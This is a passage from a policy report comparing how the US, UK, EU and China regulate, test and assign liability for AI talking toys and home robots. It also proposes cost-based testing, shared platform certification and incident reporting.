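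Oregon and Washington offer a third model, in which their legislatures passed rules for chatbots in general. The Toy Association expects these rules to reach AI products of all kinds. Both bills require companies to tell users they are talking to AI, respond to signs of self-harm and avoid encouraging emotional dependence. Oregon's also bans reward systems that encourage longer use. Unlike the bans, rules like these would apply equally to the bear and the app. But a company would have to decide what counts as encouraging dependence, and no outside laboratory would check its decision before sale.

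### Could federal law override the bans?

In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also called for a federal law that would override many of these laws but not child safety protections. According to The Toy Association's summary, the White House framework of March 2026 supports stronger protection for minors and warns against different AI rules in every state.

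Neither document cancels a state law. Only Congress or a court can do that. The exception for child safety suggests that the toy bans are not the administration's main target, but it applies to the proposed legislation and does not stop the task force from suing.

A toy maker might also argue that federal product safety law overrides the bans, because states generally cannot set their own requirements for a risk of injury that a federal safety standard already covers. But ASTM F963 has no rule about conversation, and the CPSC's statement that it has no authority over emotional harm makes that argument harder to support.

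A free speech challenge is probably a more serious threat. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children, because the games were protected speech and the state had not shown that they caused harm. Toy makers could make the same argument about a talking bear, and the states have little measured evidence of harm to cite. The states could answer that they are restricting a product's functions, such as memory and simulated friendship, regardless of the ideas it expresses. They could also question whether a language model's output is anybody's speech, which courts have not settled.

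### The United Kingdom

Great Britain has no general AI law like the EU's. Its Toys (Safety) Regulations 2011 come from the European directive that the EU will replace in 2030. Like the directive, they set a general safety requirement and offer a choice between self-assessment and assessment by an approved body, Britain's equivalent of a notified body. As in the EU, there is no standard for laboratories to follow when testing what a toy says. Northern Ireland still follows EU toy law, so its rules may diverge from Great Britain's after 2030.

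Ministers could use the Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 to require conversation tests for talking toys without another act of Parliament. The Act gives them broad powers to regulate product risks, follow or depart from EU rules, and put duties on online marketplaces. It does not itself require conversation tests, and it adds little to a toy's safety until ministers use those powers. It also defines a product as a tangible item, so a children's chatbot app on its own would need a different law.

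Britain has more definite rules on security. Since April 2024, makers of most connected consumer products have had to meet three requirements. They may not use the same default password on every unit, they must publish a way to report security flaws, and they must state how long they will provide updates. Makers declare their own compliance, without an outside test. Fines can reach £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

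These rules are cheap to follow and would have helped in some of the known incidents. A published contact for security reports could have helped the researchers who found Bondu's open console reach the right person sooner. But none of the three rules would have required Bondu to restrict who could log in to its console, or DJI to check which vacuum an owner could access. Manufacturers can also state a very short update period, because the law sets no minimum.

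British data protection law covers recordings of children, and the regulator's code on services for children has a section on connected toys. Under the code, companies should collect only the data they need and make it obvious when a device is listening. Like COPPA, the code mostly covers how companies handle what a child says, rather than how the toy answers.

The Online Safety Act 2023 usually does not fill that gap, because it was designed around social media and search engines. It covers services on which users can encounter one another's posts, services that search several websites, and sites that publish pornography. A toy bear that talks privately with one child usually does none of these things. If it searched the live web to answer a question, it might count as a search service, so the Act could cover one bear but not another that gives the same bad answer.

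In February 2026 the government announced that it would extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all AI chatbots. This would help with material such as encouragement of suicide, but much less with ordinary toys, because it is not a crime for a toy to tell a four-year-old where the family keeps its knives. Preventing that answer would require the Act's separate duties on content harmful to children, or a toy standard.

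### China

China divides responsibility for the safety of AI products between product regulators and internet regulators. Toys must meet the mandatory national standard GB 6675, which covers mechanical hazards, flammability and harmful chemicals. Many kinds, including electric and plastic toys, also need China Compulsory Certification before sale, for which an authorised body tests a sample and inspects the factory. As in the United States, third-party testing covers the physical toy but not its conversation.

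An AI toy's conversations fall under China's rules on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023. A company that offers a generative AI service to the public must prevent illegal content and take steps to stop minors from relying on the service too heavily. Services that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. A toy brand that rents a registered model therefore starts with one that has already been tested.

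A 2024 technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee describes that test. The provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions. For a manual check, reviewers draw at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable, so a model could pass with 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000. But the questions concern political content, discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of personal rights more than the things a small child might ask. The provider also tests the model, not the finished bear with its microphone and instructions. Britain and the United States have no comparable official pass mark for conversation.

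Draft rules that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 address concerns about AI toys much more directly. They cover products and services that imitate a human personality and interact emotionally with users, as many talking teddy bears do. The draft would require a guardian's consent before a service offers emotional companionship to a minor. Guardians would be able to see summaries of use, set time limits and block particular characters. Services would remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use.

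The draft also forbids companion services from obstructing users who want to leave. Testers could check compliance with this rule without deciding how much attachment is too much.

The draft would require a provider to carry out a safety assessment when it launched a human-like service, made major changes to it, or reached one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The user thresholds could cover a shared platform that serves many small brands. The provider would do the assessment itself but would have to send the report to the authorities.

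Most of this protection doesn't cover exports. The 2023 rules and the draft apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China, and compulsory certification applies only to products on the Chinese market. A factory in Shantou that makes a bear for an American brand must meet American toy law, but it may legally use a different model and different filters from the ones it uses at home. An American parent therefore can't assume that a toy made in China follows Chinese rules on AI companions.

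Data is a partial exception. China's personal information law covers personal data handled inside China, so it should apply if a child in Ohio talks to a toy bear whose server is in Shenzhen. The law treats all personal data of children under 14 as sensitive and requires a parent's consent to handle it. An American family would find it very hard to use those rights from abroad.

### Who must test, and when

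The table covers talking toys. Where a row says that nobody must test, a company may still be liable after something goes wrong.

| Country | Harm | Who must test or assess | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Physical injury | Independent laboratory that the CPSC accepts | Before sale, then regularly |
| United States | Loss of privacy or security | The company, through its own security programme | From the first collection of a child's data |
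| United States | Harmful conversation or attachment | Nobody under federal law; California and New York ban many companion toys | No test before or after sale |
| United Kingdom | Physical injury | Maker, or an approved body if standards do not cover the hazard | Before sale |
| United Kingdom | Weak security | Maker, against three basic requirements | Before sale |
| United Kingdom | Harmful conversation | Maker, under the general safety duty, with no set test | Before sale |
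| China | Physical injury | Authorised certification body for many toys | Before sale |
| China | Prohibited content | Provider of the AI service | Before public launch |
| China | Emotional dependence | Provider of the AI service, under the 2025 draft | At launch, after major changes and at set user numbers |

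## Inspections, recalls and who pays for checking

European authorities issued 4,671 alerts about dangerous products in 2025, the most since their shared warning system, Safety Gate, began in 2003. Toys made up 16% of the alerts, or about 750, according to the European Commission (*Commission's 2025 Safety Gate Report shows increased action against dangerous products*, 2026). More than half of all alerts concerned harmful chemicals, 14% concerned injuries and 9% concerned choking. Authorities also reported 5,794 follow-up actions (such as recalls, border stops and orders to remove online listings), 35% more than in 2024.

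### Alerts and recalls that involve AI

The Commission's summary has no category for AI behaviour, so it doesn't show how many alerts concerned a toy's answers or a robot's decisions. In the US, the CPSC issued a record 542 recalls and warnings in 2025, up 32%, but probably none concerned a toy's conversation, because the agency does not treat that as a hazard.

Even a count of zero would be weak evidence that AI devices behave well, because an alert depends on what inspectors look for:

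alerts ≈ dangerous products × share inspected × chance that an inspection finds the fault

Suppose shops sell 1,000 kinds of talking toy that give dangerous answers. If inspectors examine 2% of them, and one examination in 20 includes a conversation long enough to reveal the problem, authorities would issue about one alert. These numbers are invented, but the share of examinations that include such a conversation is probably small, because no official test of a toy's conversation exists in Europe or the United States.

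A low count would be somewhat better evidence about severe physical harm, because fires and serious burns tend to reach the authorities through hospitals, insurers or the press, even if nobody connects them to software.

Authorities can use Safety Gate to report products with software faults, if they look for them. In 2019 Iceland reported a children's smartwatch from the German company ENOX because strangers could locate a child or call the watch through its poorly protected server. The alert led to a recall order. An authority could also report a toy that gives dangerous answers, but would first need a way to show that the answers are dangerous.

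### What test purchases find

Most cheap toys from unknown online sellers fail laboratory tests. Toy Industries of Europe, the toy makers' trade association, bought 70 toys on seven marketplaces, including AliExpress, Amazon, Shein and Temu, for *The online toy safety gap* (2025). All were unbranded or from unknown brands, and all came from sellers outside the EU. Only three passed every test. The most common danger was small parts, found in 26 toys, and children could reach the batteries in seven.

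The association had picked 13 of its purchases because they looked like toys that had already failed or appeared in Safety Gate, and all 13 failed. If the total of 70 includes them, 47 of the other 57 failed, or 82%. The association represents companies that compete with these sellers, and it appears to have paid for the tests itself.

Other organisations with different interests also found high failure rates. RNZ (2025) reported on tests by consumer groups in Germany, France, Denmark and Belgium. Which?, a British consumer group, ran its own tests and published the results in *Over 90% of toys we bought from online marketplaces 'illegal' to sell*. The European Commission's *Radio-controlled toys tested for signal interference* (2026) describes a narrower check funded by the EU.

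| Organiser | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Toy Industries of Europe | 70 toys from unknown brands | 86% had safety problems |
| Consumer groups, reported by RNZ | More than 160 products from Temu and Shein | More than 60% had failures |
| Which? | Toys from online marketplaces | More than 90% were illegal to sell in the UK |
| European Commission | 88 radio-controlled toys | 60% failed interference standards |

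These percentages measure different things. A toy can be illegal because of a missing address, and radio interference does not hurt the child holding the toy. None of the samples represents all toys on sale. But the rates are so high that the typical unknown seller probably does not test its products at all. Toy Industries of Europe says basic laboratory tests would have caught every hazard it found, and many of the toys failed because of their design rather than a fault in one unit.

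The sellers' documents were little help. The listing for one toy, a pair of light-up "trick thumbs" with accessible batteries, showed test reports for a different product, apparently from a different factory. Another seller's declaration, dated November 2020, cited a standard from 2021. Buyers had described some of the same dangers in their reviews, so a marketplace could have found those toys without laboratory tests.

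The association checked toys for physical and chemical hazards, but not for what they say. Its results are still relevant to AI, because a seller that skips a simple test for small parts is unlikely to pay for testing a toy in thousands of conversations.

Toy Industries of Europe's *New EU Safety Gate report* (2026) attributes about 97% of toy alerts to "rogue traders" who ignore the law. It also notes that authorities inspect toys more often than most products, which raises the number of alerts. Stricter rules would do little about traders who ignore the existing ones, but this argument is weaker for AI toys. FoloToy, Miko and Bondu were identifiable companies with websites and staff who replied to complaints, and their products still had serious faults.

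### Fines for Temu and AliExpress

The EU has started to punish marketplaces themselves under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risk that people will use them to sell illegal goods. In May 2026 the Commission fined Temu €200 million for a poor risk assessment (European Commission, *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act*, 2026). In test purchases that an independent organisation had made for the Commission, a very high percentage of the chargers failed basic safety tests, and many baby toys contained too much of a harmful chemical or had parts that came off.

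The EU then fined AliExpress €550 million in July. The company called the fine "disproportionate" and pointed to its spending on product safety (Corder, 2026, *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine*). Temu's proposed remedies include a risk analysis specific to its platform and better measures of whether its controls work. The Commission accepted that plan in October (The Brussels Times, 2026, *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law*).

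Three weeks later the Commission announced a second set of findings, which are still preliminary. Its *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act* describes Temu's product checks and penalties for sellers as ineffective. The Brussels Times' *Temu faces monumental fines as EU flags weak safeguards for unsafe products* (2026) gives the details. Temu asks for test reports on only a very small share of products and often does not read them. It classes toys as high-risk but does not prioritise them for physical checks. When it closes one of a seller's shops, the seller can keep selling through another.

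Temu could now face a further fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue. This gives it a strong reason to improve, and no single toy seller could pay so much. But the first case took 19 months from its formal opening to the fine, longer than many cheap toys stay on sale. The law also fines platforms for failings in their systems of controls, so a fine does not remove a particular toy from sale or compensate a child who choked on it.

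### American inspectors and laboratories

The CPSC is issuing more warnings with fewer people. Mondaq's *CPSC notification requirements, recalls and recent enforcement actions* reports that the agency's 2026 budget request covered 459 full-time staff, down from about 545 in 2024. Product Safety Letter's *CPSC Budget Request Is for Reduction to $135 Million* (2026) reports that the agency's latest request keeps staffing at that level but cuts the budget to $135 million. Congress last set the budget at about $151 million.

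The agency presents the record number of recalls and warnings as proof of its effectiveness. Former staff interviewed for Consumer Reports' *The Tiny Government Agency That Protects Americans From Dangerous Products Is Broken* fear it is weaker than ever. In CBS News' *A mom pushed for a toy regulation after her baby died*, two former commissioners say the cuts are hurting consumers. Both sides could be partly right. A warning takes the agency much less work than a recall because it needs no agreement with the seller, but it leaves owners without a refund or a repair. Corporate Compliance Insights notes that the agency often struggles to contact foreign sellers, or even to identify them.

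The CPSC also lacked a quorum, the minimum number of members it needs for many formal decisions, until two new commissioners took office. The second did so on 8 September 2026 (CPSC, *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze*, 2026).

Compulsory laboratory tests depend on honest laboratories. The CPSC withdrew its acceptance of four Chinese laboratories that had issued unreliable or falsified reports. GAO, Congress's auditor, found in *Consumer Product Safety Commission* that the CPSC checks whether laboratories are accredited but does not analyse which independent laboratories passed products that later broke the rules. The CPSC agreed to GAO's recommendations. If it required conversation tests, it would need to watch the laboratories more closely, because a false report on a chatbot is harder to expose than one on lead paint.

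### Why a low price weakens assurance

A safety assessment costs about the same whether a company sells a few thousand toys or half a million. If a tester earns $40 an hour, for example, an assessment consisting of 3,000 ten-minute conversations would cost roughly $20,000.

| Units sold | Cost per toy | Share of a $14 price |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | $4.00 | 29% |
| 50,000 | $0.40 | 3% |
| 500,000 | $0.04 | 0.3% |

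Few prices for safety checks are public, because laboratories usually quote for each product. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that a typical high-risk system would cost its supplier €6,000 to €7,000 in compliance work and €3,000 to €7,500 in verification. Spread over 5,000 toys, that is €1.80 to €2.90 each. The estimate is only a rough guide for toys, because the Commission based it on systems worth about €170,000.

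Automated tests could be far cheaper. At the token prices that Chinese toy makers reported, 3,000 conversations of ten exchanges each would cost about 200 yuan, or $28. Even if using a second model to score the answers cost ten times as much, the total would be about $300, or 6 cents a toy for the smallest seller. A company would still have to pay someone to write the questions and review the worst answers. Even so, cost is a poor excuse for skipping conversation tests entirely, though it is a better one for not testing with real children or not checking how well the microphone picks up speech.

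Short product lives make the problem worse. A brand that sells a toy for one season has to recover the whole cost in that season, and may have moved on to another toy before an inspector finishes checking the first. It also has little reason to pay for security updates or new tests afterwards.

Sellers who can vanish have less to fear from a fine. Suppose a seller saves $20,000 by skipping an assessment, has a 2% chance of getting caught, and would pay in only one case out of ten. The fine would need to exceed $10 million to make the assessment worthwhile:

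$20,000 ÷ (0.02 × 0.1) = $10,000,000

No court would impose that on a company whose 5,000 toys brought in $70,000. A marketplace that refused to list the toy without a genuine test report would be much more effective, because the seller would immediately lose its sales.

Shipping products directly from abroad to buyers removes another check. When a shop imports 5,000 bears in a container, it must confirm that the maker has done its assessment, and customs can sample the whole shipment by opening one box. If 5,000 families order the bears from abroad themselves, no shop confirms the assessment, and customs would have to sample 5,000 separate parcels. About 4.6 billion low-value parcels entered the EU in 2024, so customs officers can open only a tiny fraction.

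Under EU law, a "responsible person" based in the EU is meant to take the importer's place. This person or firm must confirm that the safety documents exist and tell authorities about known risks. Toy Industries of Europe found that just eight people or firms acted as the responsible person for 38 of the 70 toys it examined, and all 38 had safety problems. Some of the addresses appeared to be private homes. Marketplaces must show the responsible person's name but need not check that the person has agreed to the role.

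AI also makes products harder to check, because even a careful brand can test only a sample of the answers from a model it rents. The smallest brands have the least power to demand information from the model provider, since their business is worth so little to it.

### From the model provider to the court

Many parties could check an AI toy, and they have very different duties. The table gives the position in the EU.

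| Party | What it can check | What it must check | How it may have to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The model's general behaviour and signs of misuse | Its own model documentation, with exceptions for open models | Compensation for a defective component |
| Module supplier | The wireless part and its software | Security, from December 2027 | Compensation for a defective component |
| Manufacturer or brand | The finished toy | All the toy's hazards, before sale | Recall costs, fines and compensation |
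| Importer | Documents and samples | That the maker has done the assessment | Recall costs, fines and compensation |
| Marketplace | Sellers, listings, reviews and test purchases | Sellers' details and some listings; wider risks if it is very large | Fines; compensation in limited cases |
| Test laboratory | The sample it receives | Whatever the client orders | Lost accreditation; claims from clients |
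| Notified body | The design and a sample | The legal requirements, where outside assessment applies | Lost authorisation; damages under national law |
| Authority | Any product on sale | An adequate selection of products | Its public budget |
| Insurer | Anything it asks about before offering cover | Nothing | Claims that the policy covers |
| Court | Evidence from both sides, after harm | The case before it | Nothing; it orders others to pay |

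Model providers and marketplaces have safety information that the law does not require them to use. A model provider can see which accounts send it children's questions. A marketplace can read complaints about every copy of a toy, even when sellers list it under different names. A laboratory may know only about the one sample it tests, which the maker may have chosen carefully.

Makers pay for most routine checking and pass the cost on to buyers. Taxpayers fund the authorities, although EU countries may let an authority recover its costs from a company whose product breaks the rules. This works only if the company still exists. Consumer groups and researchers have paid for most of the public evidence on what AI toys say, and they have no comparable way to recover their costs.

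In 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) ruled that Amazon is a distributor of the goods it stores and ships for other sellers, which makes it responsible for recalls of those goods. Amazon challenged the ruling in court. A marketplace that only connects buyers to factories abroad can more easily argue that it is not a distributor.

Insurers could become useful private inspectors. An insurer might demand test results from a toy brand, charge more to cover a toy with a long memory, or refuse to cover a brand that changes AI models without telling the insurer. For now, some insurers are moving away from covering AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. A brand with ordinary liability insurance should therefore check whether its policy covers claims over what its toys say.

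### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the EU market after 9 December 2026. Earlier products stay under the 1985 rules. An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage, but they do not have to prove that anyone was careless.

The directive expressly treats software as a product, whether it runs on the toy or on a server. A digital service that a toy needs for one of its functions counts as part of the toy. The manufacturer remains liable for defects caused by a later update under its control or by its failure to supply a necessary security update. A brand that switches its bear to a worse AI model could not defend itself by showing that the bear was safe when it left the factory.

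Victims also get help proving a defect. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence and must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. The court must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the victim suffered. The company can try to rebut either presumption. These rules would help the parents of a child who choked on one of the toys that failed the association's tests. They would help less if a toy gave a child a dangerous answer, because no specific requirement covers what a toy may tell a child.

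Even with these rules, liability for a toy bear's advice is a difficult question. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of a reader who had a toxic skin reaction after following advice in an Austrian newspaper column. The column said to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A toy maker could argue that a bear's instructions for lighting a match are also just information and don't make the toy defective.

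The family could reply, with good reason, that the newspaper only carried a columnist's words, while the bear's software produces the answer, and software is now a product. Under the directive, courts must also consider foreseeable use and the needs of the people a product is for, which favours a four-year-old more than a newspaper reader. But no court has yet decided such a case under the new rules.

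Compensation covers injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. A diagnosed anxiety disorder could count, but a parent's worry that a child has grown too fond of a toy bear would not. With current research, it would be very hard to prove that the bear caused the disorder.

A family can claim against the manufacturer and, if the manufacturer is outside the EU, also against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. If there is neither, the company that stored and shipped the toy may be liable. A marketplace is liable only if it appears to be the seller, or to control the seller, and then fails to name a responsible company within a month. The model provider could be liable for a defective component, but it would probably argue that its model worked as a general model should and that the brand's instructions or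 filters were at fault.

The directive does not require companies to carry insurance. A family could win a case against a responsible person who works from a spare room and still collect nothing. Liability therefore gives large brands and model providers a good reason to test their products, but it has little effect on the sellers whose toys fail most often.

### The toy passport

From August 2030, every toy sold in the EU must have a digital product passport, which replaces the declaration of conformity. The passport is an online record, opened by scanning a code on the toy, that identifies the maker and lists the laws and standards the toy is supposed to meet. The maker must also enter the toy's identifier in a central EU register. Customs computers will check the identifier on each import declaration against the register and block any toy that has no match.

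A match proves only that somebody registered the toy, not that anyone tested it. Under the regulation, release by customs is not evidence that a toy complies either. The seller of the trick thumbs chose its certificates carelessly and could presumably have filled in a passport the same way. The passport also does not have to list the AI model or its version, so it could stay the same even if the bear's behaviour changed completely.

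The passport should still make enforcement cheaper. Authorities could search for every toy from one maker, or every toy that shares a suspicious certificate, instead of reading labels one at a time. After finding a dangerous toy, they could block later shipments with the same identifier. A determined seller could register the toy again under a new name, so inspectors would need a way to spot copies.

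The United States has begun a system in which importers send certificate data electronically to the Consumer Product Safety Commission. The Government Accountability Office found that the commission had no plan for making sure importers comply.

### Certifying a shared platform once

Many brands use the same module, software platform and model, so an assessor could examine the shared parts once. Radio regulation in the United States already works partly this way, since a product maker can often rely on a wireless module's existing approval. Small brands would benefit most from shared assessments, and a supplier could use its certificate to win customers.

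Suppose a platform has 150 brands and 1.5 million devices, about the size of Xiaozhi AI. If each brand paid $20,000 for a full assessment, the total would be $3 million, or $2 a device. If the platform instead paid $200,000 for a much deeper examination and each brand paid $2,000 to test its own changes, the total would be $500,000, or 33 cents a device. These prices are invented, but sharing the main examination would save money at most plausible prices.

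The security evidence supports this proposal. An assessor could have found flaws like those at Bondu and DJI by testing who could log in to the server and what each account could reach. The proposal is less suited to checking what a toy says, because a brand can write its own instructions, lengthen the toy's memory or let owners switch models, as FoloToy did. A certificate for the platform should therefore state which settings it covers and lapse when a brand goes outside them. An assessor's mistake would also affect all 150 brands, so the shared examination has to be much more thorough than an ordinary one.

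### Conditions on renting a model

The Cambridge researchers and PIRG's president both want model providers to take more responsibility for who puts their models in toys. A provider could ask each toy maker for the age of its users, a copy of its filters and a test report before allowing more than a few hundred conversations a day.

Under such a condition, OpenAI would have caught Kumma before it went on sale, if it had read the report with any care. The suspension came only after PIRG's tests. Checking a few hundred toy makers would be a small expense for a company of OpenAI's size, though the delay could matter to a brand that hopes to go from prototype to mass production in weeks.

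A dishonest maker could evade the condition by describing its toy as a general assistant, renting a model through an intermediary or downloading an open one. The condition would therefore work best as a legal duty on all commercial providers, including platforms that resell access. If only one provider imposed it, the least careful brands would move to a competitor. A provider that took on the duty might also face more claims when a toy it had approved went wrong, which helps explain why providers prefer to leave safety to their customers.

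### Standards, labels and new tests after updates

Feldman, the Cambridge researchers and the Reason Foundation all favour standards for AI toys, though Feldman wants the industry to write them. Most parents in BSI's survey also considered a safety mark important.

A standard for AI toys could soon cover dangerous household advice, sexual content, access to a child's recordings, and whether the toy stops when told to, because testers know how to check all of these. The standard could not yet set a sound limit on a child's attachment to the toy, so a company whose toy passed should not be able to advertise it as good for a child's emotional development.

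Labels help only when shoppers can trust them. In the marketplace tests, some certificates were for the wrong product, and Miko had a privacy certification while outsiders could download its robot's replies. A useful label would link to a page on the certifier's site that lists the toy, the model, the software version and the date of the last test. Unlike a mark printed on a box, the page could also show when a certificate had lapsed.

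China's draft rules and American toy law both require new checks after major changes, though the American rule covers only the physical toy. If it also covered the toy's conversation, makers would have to test again when they replaced the model, which would keep the results current.

A full human assessment after each update would be too expensive for many brands. Four a year would cost $80,000 at the illustrative price, or $16 a toy for a brand that sells 5,000. A better rule would require the cheap automated test after every change and a human assessment only after a new model, a longer memory or a worse automated score. A laboratory could keep the test questions secret and send them through the maker's server itself, so that the maker could not prepare for them. It would also have to compare the server's answers with those of a toy bought in a shop, in case the maker had connected the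 laboratory to a safer version.

### Reporting incidents

Companies in the EU must report serious accidents involving their products, and American companies must tell the CPSC about a potentially dangerous defect, normally within 24 hours. But a toy that discusses sex with a five-year-old causes no accident in the usual sense, so its maker probably wouldn't have to report it.

A broader reporting duty could cover explicit or dangerous answers to children, unauthorised access to recordings, and unexpected movement or heating. Both the brand and the company that runs the shared platform should report, since the platform company may be the only one able to see a pattern across brands.

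Reporting costs little for a company that already keeps logs. Reading the reports costs more, and an agency with 459 staff for thousands of kinds of product could easily receive more than it can read. A duty to report would also encourage some makers to stop keeping logs, which would protect privacy but leave less evidence of failures. Legislators could reduce that problem by requiring makers to keep short safety records with details such as the time, software version and type of failure, but not the child's words.

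### Units, child users and physical power

A government with few inspectors could use the number of units sold to decide which devices get the most expensive checks, because sales rise with both the possible harm and the maker's ability to pay. A $20,000 assessment spread over 500,000 toys costs 4 cents per toy, which is hard to object to. Heim and Koessler suggested a similar criterion for frontier models, the number of users, and China's draft rules set user thresholds for companion services.

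Sellers could avoid a threshold by dividing their sales among several names. Toy Industries of Europe found apparently identical toys with different sellers, manufacturers and responsible persons. Authorities should therefore count devices on the shared platform, which is much harder to split up. A threshold based on past sales would still not protect the first buyers, so every toy needs some checks from the first unit.

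Whether a company aims a product at children is the better trigger for checks on its conversation, because it applies from the first sale and doesn't require counting sales. A company should not be able to avoid the checks just by labelling a plush bear for ages 16 to 18. PIRG, Fairplay and many other child safety groups have campaigned for checks like these on AI toys. The cost would fall hardest on small brands with good intentions, which is a reason to combine the trigger with cheap automated tests and shared certificates.

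For robots, a limit on physical power would be more useful than either number. Toy standards already restrict the energy of projectiles, and regulators could extend such limits to any device that a model can move. A robot vacuum with 0.18 joules of kinetic energy might need only the maker's own tests, while a humanoid with 39 joules would need testing by an outside laboratory. Regulators should calculate the energy from the highest speed the hardware allows, since software can change any lower limit. The rule would also need separate entries for heaters, locks and devices that handle medicine, because they can do serious harm with hardly any force.
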